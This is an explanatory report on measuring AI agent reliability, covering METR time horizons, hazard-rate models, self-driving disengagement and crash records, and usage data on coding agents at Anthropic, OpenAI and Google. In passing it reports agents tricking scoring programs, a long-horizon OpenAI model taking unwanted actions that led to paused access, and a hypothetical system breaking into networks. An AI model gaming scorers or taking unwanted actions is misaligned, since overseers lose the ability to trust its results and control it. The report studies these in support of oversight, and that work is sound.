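Repeated runs in a sandbox can separate bad luck from inability, which a single run can't do. They also let researchers change one condition, such as the wording of the instructions, and see which tasks the agent then completes more reliably. The evidence about any one task gets stronger with more runs. An agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding in 20 runs out of 20. To show with the usual 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at a task at least 99% of the time, an evaluator would need about 300 runs without a failure. For 99.9%, they would need about 3,000.

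Even 3,000 runs would only show how the agent performs under the conditions of the test. The simulated customers in Thinkingbox never misremember a booking, change their minds or lose patience. Rabanser and colleagues point out that companies move databases, change data formats and update tools after a test is over. They recommend repeating tests at regular intervals and varying the conditions. Their results suggest that wording deserves particular attention, because an agent can pass every run of a task and still fail when a customer phrases the same request differently.

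A benchmark also gives each task equal weight. Li and colleagues don't claim that their 507 tasks are a representative sample of business work. One of the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed might come up twice a year in one company and 200 times a day in another. To predict how often the agent would fail at either company, the owner would need to know how common each kind of request is there.

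The most important difference from ordinary work is probably the reset between runs, which removes any effect that one mistake has on later work. An agent that manages a hotel's bookings for a month uses the same database throughout. If it enters a wrong date on Monday and nobody notices, it may rely on that date on Tuesday when it offers the room to someone else.

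## Experiments on how success falls as tasks get longer

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Its researchers give the same tasks to skilled people and AI agents, and time the people. They then calculate each agent's time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that the agent has a given chance of completing, usually 50%.

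By November 2026, the best public models had a horizon of about a working week. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, and agents typically finish several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects reading the horizon as the length of time a model can work alone.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR's January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each task comes with clear instructions and a program that scores the result.

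To find the human time, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that people typically make about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate.

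Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, correct those scores, and fit a logistic curve to the results. If h is the 50% horizon, the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where β determines how steeply success falls. When β is 1, an agent has an 80% chance of success on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and a 20% chance on tasks four times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study in early 2025, came close to this. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

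### The current figures

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

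Time horizons used to grow more slowly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes in 2023, GPT-5 had one of three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did not match human performance.

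Epoch AI, a research organisation, got a similar result when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The week-long horizon therefore applies mainly to work that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on AI companies' internal work are far shorter.

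### Half-lives and declining hazards

A single horizon doesn't show how well an agent does on shorter or longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the task would take a human. If so, the hazard rate is constant, and the 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task would have a 25% chance of finishing a similar task twice as long.

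Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Under the rule, the horizon for any success rate p is ln p / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 0.25 times, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

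Gus Hamilton later tested this rule by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's results. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 0.5 to the power (t/h)ᵏ, where k is the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). Ord puts the typical shape at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

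The choice of curve makes an enormous difference to high success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two curves give these figures:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Success on a one-hour task | 96% | 88% |
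| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% |

With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 16 hours × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or 0.0145 × 16 hours, which is about 14 minutes. The Weibull curve raises 0.0145 to the power 1/0.6 before multiplying, which makes the result about 17 times smaller. An agent whose hazard declines succeeds more often on very long tasks than a constant hazard would suggest, but less often on short ones.

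An owner who wants to leave an agent unsupervised may well need 99% success, but the data are least informative at that level. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that the logistic curve can give a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

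METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct answers to 1% of the short tasks, a perfect agent would score only 99% on them.

Another reason not to take the far end of these curves literally is that it doesn't match how anyone would judge an employee's reliability. With a 16-hour horizon and the human shape of 0.37, a person would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take less than about 0.6 seconds. Ord had already suggested in 2025 that the human curve might be misleading because it combines people of different abilities.

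METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in much the same way as the 50% and 80% horizons. If the 99% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about 22 months to reach 16 hours from 14 minutes, but about three years from 50 seconds.

### What the curve can't show about a single run

METR's horizon data record only whether each run succeeded, not when it failed, although the word "hazard" may suggest otherwise. The curve also doesn't track any single run over time, because its points for short and long tasks come from different tasks.

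This matters because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to decline when it is constant on every task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and the other half are hard, with a 70% chance:

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
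| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 72.9% | 2.7% | 37.8% | 16% |

The agent's hazard stays constant on both kinds of task. Its average success rate falls more slowly after the first hour because it already fails almost all the hard tasks by then. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more dependable.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if an agent's 80% horizon on METR's logistic curve is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, the whole curve could come from tasks with constant hazards that differ only in difficulty. The same is true of any Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1. Hazards that rise within every task could also produce these curves. So although Hamilton's result is a good description of how success varies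 across METR's tasks, it doesn't establish how the hazard changes as an agent works through one of them.

Running the same task several times can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, four runs of a one-hour task are as likely to all succeed as one run of a four-hour task with the same hazard. The ordinary 50% horizon should then be four times the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time (the 50% point for pass^4). Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which found a ratio of only about 2.3 to 2.4.

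Runs of the same task therefore end the same way more often than they would if hazards were constant. In Zhao's model, such strong agreement means that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. That spread alone would make average success fall more slowly with length than it does. To match the actual curve, the hazard within each task has to rise, and the figures from the four-run analysis correspond to a shape of about 1.6. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites also found shapes above 1 in METR's data after correcting for differences in difficulty. A rising hazard is the opposite of what Hamilton's curve seems to show.

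### When a longer task makes the first steps harder

Even the corrected shape assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. End results normally can't show whether this is true, because success would fall more steeply with length either if long tasks had harder early steps or if the hazard rose during the task.

Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and at each step it had to multiply the previous result by one coefficient and add another. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to a separate 24-step chain, so any difference in accuracy on those steps had to come from being part of a longer task.

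Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, attempted 100 of these chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Zhao also tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on tasks of 48 and 96 steps. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer task.

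Most of Qwen3-8B's difficulty seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt. When Zhao gave it the long lists but asked for only the first 24 results, it still did worse than with short lists. Asking for more results made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect.

Zhao checked each step of the 48-step runs, so the results also show how accuracy changed within a run. In the first Qwen3-8B experiment, about 72% of the runs had the first 24 steps right. With a constant hazard on each chain, at least 51% of the runs would have had all 48 steps right, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% did. So the hazard did rise during the run on this task.

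Both models are small, and arithmetic chains are very different from software engineering, so these percentages don't carry over to METR's tasks. They do show that an agent's record on one-hour jobs isn't a safe guide to how it will do in the first hour of a day-long job. Checking the work at fixed points during long jobs would provide better evidence.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian examined this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to be curved, and estimated each task's difficulty from which systems had solved it.

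The time humans needed for a task predicted its difficulty for the AI systems well overall, but not between about two and 30 minutes. In that range the fitted line was nearly flat, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult than a three-minute one. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The bent line also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did, on all 12 of the researchers' measures.

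METR's method may still track ability quite well, even where the number of minutes is misleading. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their direct estimates of each system's ability, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. The weakness affects older models most, since the newest ones have horizons far beyond 30 minutes. But the line may not stay straight for tasks that take weeks, and Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking it again whenever METR adds longer tasks.

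The times humans take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 16-hour estimate could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

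METR's times also leave out people who tried a task and failed. The same censoring problem arises when an evaluator stops counting an agent's failures at a fixed limit. Someone who gives up after six hours might have needed ten, so ignoring that attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. No one has tested whether METR assigned its strongest professionals to the hardest tasks. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and this could affect the doubling time as well.

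The problem has been worst for long tasks. In the January version of the test, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find a programmer willing to take that much time away from other work.

Because there were so few long tasks, each one had a large influence on the estimates. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes Joel Becker of METR as saying that adding or removing one task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

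Changing the tasks also changes the results for shorter horizons. When METR moved to the January version, one GPT-4 model's horizon fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes most of the changes in individual horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a logistic curve and a constant-hazard model to AI results on a large collection of mathematical programming problems. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary rather than an account of how the models' reasoning breaks down. The two methods ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. This agreement is reassuring for comparisons between models, but it doesn't settle the 99%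 horizon, where similar-looking curves give very different values.

### What a 50% horizon means for unsupervised work

METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, because neither the people nor the agents attempting the tasks know the project beforehand. An employee who already knows the company's code might finish the same work much sooner. METR also says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which often involves other people and has no automatic score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically.

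A series of short tasks does not add up to a long task in METR's sense. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A month of independent hotel bookings may therefore be a month of unsupervised work, but METR would not count it as a month-long task.

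*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from Gary Marcus's newsletter, makes a version of a more basic objection, that an agent that fails half the time needs somebody to check its work. An agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time can be extremely useful if a person reviews each result and keeps the good ones. Sending its results straight to customers would be disastrous, because commercial use without review requires a success rate between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field.

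A 50% time horizon is the task length at which an AI system is predicted to succeed half the time, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more broadly. In 83% of cases, an AI system either passed every run of a task or failed every run, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would predict if runs were independent.

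An owner could therefore find some tasks near an agent's 50% horizon that it handles well, even if it fails half of all tasks of that length. The owner would have to test each task repeatedly, and six runs per task are not enough, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six.

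## What records of systems in use show

Once a system is doing real work, its owner can count its failures. Self-driving cars have the longest public record of this kind. From 2014, California required companies testing them on public roads to report how often a car had to return to human control, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports every year.

### When a test driver takes over

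The DMV told companies to count a disengagement whenever the car detected a failure in its own technology and gave up control, or whenever safe operation required the test driver to take over at once. Journalists ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. If the chance of a disengagement is the same on every mile, this figure is one divided by the hazard rate per mile.

But the companies didn't count the same things. Test drivers take over for many reasons, and each company had to decide afterwards which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Google, whose project later became Waymo, replayed takeovers in a simulator to see what the car would have done. Its first report listed 69 that it considered necessary for safety, and in 13 of those the simulated car hit something. Apple changed its definition partway through its 2018 report. At first it counted every takeover, which gave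 more than one per mile. From July it counted only "important" ones, which gave one in about 2,000 miles.

The roads differed as well. A car on wide suburban streets meets fewer difficulties than one in central San Francisco, so a company could improve its ranking by choosing easier routes or by doing its hardest testing in another state. It could also encourage test drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would improve its ranking but make the tests more dangerous. In 2020 Waymo publicly rejected the measure as a way to compare companies, and Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of its rival Cruise, published an article called *The Disengagement Myth*.

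Cruise's record later supported Vogt's argument. In 2022 the company reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles with a test driver, or one every 96,000 miles. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise's car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. One crash can't disprove an average, but the car made its worst mistake after a collision, which test miles rarely include.

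The count also left out remote help from Cruise's staff, which isn't a disengagement because it doesn't take a car out of autonomous mode. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that staff intervened remotely every 2.5 to five miles. Vogt said that the cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Someone who saw only the nine disengagements would have greatly overestimated how independent the cars were.

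California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes stricter requirements for permits, reporting and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a vehicle is safe enough. A background paper for a California State Assembly (2026) hearing calls the changes the most significant since the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first permitted driverless testing in 2018. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, speed or operating weather if it has safety concerns.

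Records of immobilised cars and hard braking should be harder to manipulate than a count of takeovers. A car that blocks a junction is immobilised whatever the company thinks caused it, and sensors can record hard braking without anyone judging whether it was necessary. But the counts still depend on road conditions, since a car that drives cautiously in heavy traffic may have to brake hard more often than one that drives carelessly on an empty road.

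### Crashes with nobody at the wheel

A company that removes the test driver can count crashes instead. Other road users and the police also notice crashes, so the company can't as easily exclude them by changing the definition. Crash rates can also be compared with those of human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The peer-reviewed study found 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

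The researchers worked for Waymo, but they used crash reports that the company must file with the federal government. Serious crashes are rare, which is a greater source of uncertainty. The 85% figure depends on a handful of them, so it is much less precise than the figures for minor crashes.

The crash rate reflects the whole service, including Waymo's choice of streets, its maintenance and the remote staff who can advise its cars. This makes the rate useful to a city deciding whether to permit that service. It is weaker evidence of how well the cars would drive elsewhere or without the remote staff.

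### How much a clean record proves

Deaths are so rare that a company may drive millions of miles without one. Suppose that a system fails in each trial with probability r, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for r:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

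If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a system would complete n attempts without a failure less than 5% of the time. An evaluator who sees no failures in n attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. A single failure raises that limit to about 4.7/n.

An evaluator needs about 300 runs without a failure to put an upper limit of 1% on an agent's failure rate. That limit may still be too high, because an agent that changes 200 bookings a day and fails on 1% of them will get about two wrong each day. The limit also applies only to the kind of trial in the record. If all 300 runs were of one task, it doesn't apply to other tasks. If they were 300 different tasks drawn at random from the agent's work, it applies to the average failure rate across that work, and the agent could still fail every time on a task that makes up 0.5% of it.

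The formula assumes that someone notices every failure. If the verifier catches only a share d of failures, the limit becomes 3/(nd). Luo and colleagues found that agents' own checks caught 61% of their wrong solutions. At that detection rate, 300 runs without a detected failure would only put the failure rate below 1.6%.

For cars, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, would require observing about 96 deaths, which would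 take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Even if there had been no deaths in the Waymo study's 56.7 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would have been 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. The study can show a large reduction in injuries because injuries are much more common than deaths.

California's mileage requirements are far smaller. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. If a truck drove 500,000 miles without a crash, its crash rate would probably be below one in 167,000 miles. Human drivers averaged one reported crash in about 530,000 miles, according to RAND's figures. The mileage alone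 therefore can't show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver, which is a good reason to require a safety case as well.

Every such limit also assumes that the system stays the same. A company that updates its software halfway through has two shorter records, unless it can argue that the old evidence applies to the new version. And a company that needs hundreds of millions of miles as evidence can collect them only by letting its cars drive before it has that evidence.

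### How people supervise coding agents

No regulator collects a similar count for software agents, but the companies that sell them can see much of what their customers do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from two sources, collected in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. In its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, it could see only single tool calls, such as one command or one database query.

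A Claude Code turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

These figures don't form a survival curve, because a turn can end for good or bad reasons. A turn is short if the agent finishes a small job in 30 seconds or stops to ask a sensible question, and it may be very long if the agent is stuck.

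Two other measures show how users supervised the agent. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can let it proceed automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that these users had stopped checking each step in advance and were watching for trouble instead. They may also have been attempting harder tasks.

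Interruptions are the closest thing in this record to disengagements, and counting them as failures has the same weakness. If an evaluator did so, the agent would seem to fail almost twice as often for experienced users as for beginners. Many interruptions weren't caused by a mistake. In 7% of them the user already had enough help, in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. The more common reasons were that the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%) and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

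The agent also limited its own independence. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The study couldn't determine whether the agent stopped at the right moments. According to the study, some questions may have been unnecessary, and features such as a planning mode may have prompted others.

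Anthropic concludes, on fairly good evidence, that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that the model wasn't the only cause. The same model will also work with less supervision for a user who has turned off approval requests. Autonomy in this sense depends mostly on what the user permits, so a benchmark run before release can't measure it.

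Anthropic also concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, but this conclusion is less secure. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Anthropic used Claude itself to judge which sessions had succeeded, and the tasks and the users' skill may have changed too. Anthropic also mentions METR's 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that human hours and turn lengths aren't directly comparable. The difference between them therefore isn't evidence of unused ability.

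The API data covered nearly a million tool calls. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and in manual checks it sometimes saw a human where there was none, so the true level of involvement may be lower. It may also be higher, because a customer's staff might review the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see them. The reports on driverless cars also didn't show human help, and in their case the error can go in either direction.

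### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe their own staff more closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how coding agents affect the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, without human intervention, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight hours.

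The kind of work mattered more than this difference in length. From August to mid-October, agents completed without help 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An owner could reasonably leave the first kind of work to an agent much sooner than the second.

The 25% result counts only successes without human intervention, so the remaining 75% can include tasks that an agent completed after someone helped. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) misleadingly describes the result as agents failing 75% of such tasks. Assisted successes may be common. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports from an earlier OpenAI post that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. A company can count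 assisted successes when judging whether agents are useful, but not when deciding whether to leave them unsupervised.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It did find that parts of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam used both companies' data to argue that benchmark forecasts are badly wrong. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark results into one score, and Naam converted the scores of the companies' models into METR-style time horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

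Naam also estimated that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they use the same models on both sides.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of 80%. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published percentages shows why. The table fits METR's logistic curve to the two task lengths, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the bands:

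| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points determine the curve exactly, so these data cannot test whether it fits. The 80% estimates are also far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. Still, the October estimate of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply.

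At 50% success, the gap is much smaller. Naam's ratio of 33 implies a benchmark-based 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours. If the 50% horizon is four times as long, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is about 26 hours, 12 times the estimate in the table.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the success level. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from benchmark trends. In the table, the 80% horizon barely changes between March and October, while the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold. A horizon that doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's recently has, would have grown 3.8-fold over the same seven months, so internal progress looks somewhat slower than the benchmark trend at 50% and far slower at 80%.

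Tasks that nobody could complete would help explain this pattern, and Naam's article discusses them as a possible objection. Suppose that 10% of tasks are impossible, whatever their length, perhaps because the request rests on a mistake. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must succeed at 89% of the possible ones. If its success curve on the possible tasks has a 50% horizon of four hours and the same shape as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, including the impossible ones cuts its 80% horizon from an hour to half an hour. If 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Ordinary work includes some impossible tasks, which benchmark designers try to remove.

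The hours may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to a project, so the internal horizon will look shorter if OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code. Researchers also take over from the agent when that is quicker, which rules out an unassisted success. On a benchmark, the agent could have continued and perhaps recovered.

METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a 33-fold gap, about one and a half orders of magnitude, is compatible with its measurements. The gap is evidence against applying a horizon measured on cleanly specified tasks to a company's everyday work. For judging everyday work, Naam's comparison is fair, and the internal data deserve more weight than the benchmark. But 33 can't serve as a general correction factor, because it combines differences in tasks, human times and help,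 and it would change with the chosen success rate.

### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October, so the rise in success doesn't measure a change in capability alone. The effect could be large enough to reverse the trend. Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and its users give it nine easy tasks for every hard one. Its recorded success rate is 74%. A better version completes 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, so its users trust it with more hard tasks, which now make up half of what they assign. The recorded rate falls to 65%, although the agent has improved at both kinds of work.

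An agent's record can also improve without any change in the software, because users learn what it does badly and stop asking for those things. To separate this effect from real improvement, a company could give each new version the same set of past tasks, or assign the agent a random sample of incoming work regardless of how well anyone expects it to do. The second method would also show how the agent does on tasks that people normally keep for themselves, but a company could only use it where mistakes do little harm.

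The users change too. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which Anthropic suggests is one reason the longest turns became somewhat shorter. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, fewer than two sessions per person on average. A trend in such data may come from new users rather than from a change in the agent.

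### Failures that only appear in use

Despite these problems, a record of real work covers what sandbox tests leave out, such as the actual mix of tasks and the lasting effects of earlier mistakes. It can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Staff found new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access, then used those failures to build new tests.

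## What evidence a policy use would need

OpenAI could pause access to its model because it was already monitoring how staff used the model. A regulator, or a company writing its own release rules, usually has to choose a threshold in advance and apply it to a test score. The threshold may determine whether a system is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, or whether it may work without supervision.

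### One level for two decisions

Suppose a system has a 2% chance of breaking into a company's network on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. An attacker who can make 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting in at least once. Now suppose a company wants the same system to repair its network, and each repair also has a 2% chance of success. The system would fail at 49 repairs out of 50, and its chance of getting three in a row right would be less than one in 100,000.

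The system's mean failure count is 49 and its variance is 2,450, so it is at the Autonomous Level for both jobs. That rating is a useful warning about the attacks, but it does not justify letting the system repair networks alone. A regulator could make the opposite error with System G, which is at the Limited Level because it always succeeds on 99% of its tasks and never on the rest. If its tasks were attacks, a regulator who took "Limited" to mean harmless would overlook a system that gets into 99 out of 100 networks on the first attempt.

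An attacker needs only one success and can discard the failures, so pass@k is the relevant measure of danger. The owner of an unsupervised system bears the consequences of every run, so pass^k and the severity of the failures matter more.

| | Is the system dangerous? | May it work unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | one success in many attempts | every run |
| Measure | pass@k | pass^k and severity |
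| Costliest mistake | calling a dangerous system safe | calling an unreliable system dependable |
| Score a developer would prefer | low | high |

These measures can differ widely for real systems. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports results from eight runs of each task. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts, but it passed 87% of the tasks at least once and 44% all eight times. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed similar shares of single attempts, 29% and 28%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 18% of the tasks all eight times and Kimi K3 passed almost none.

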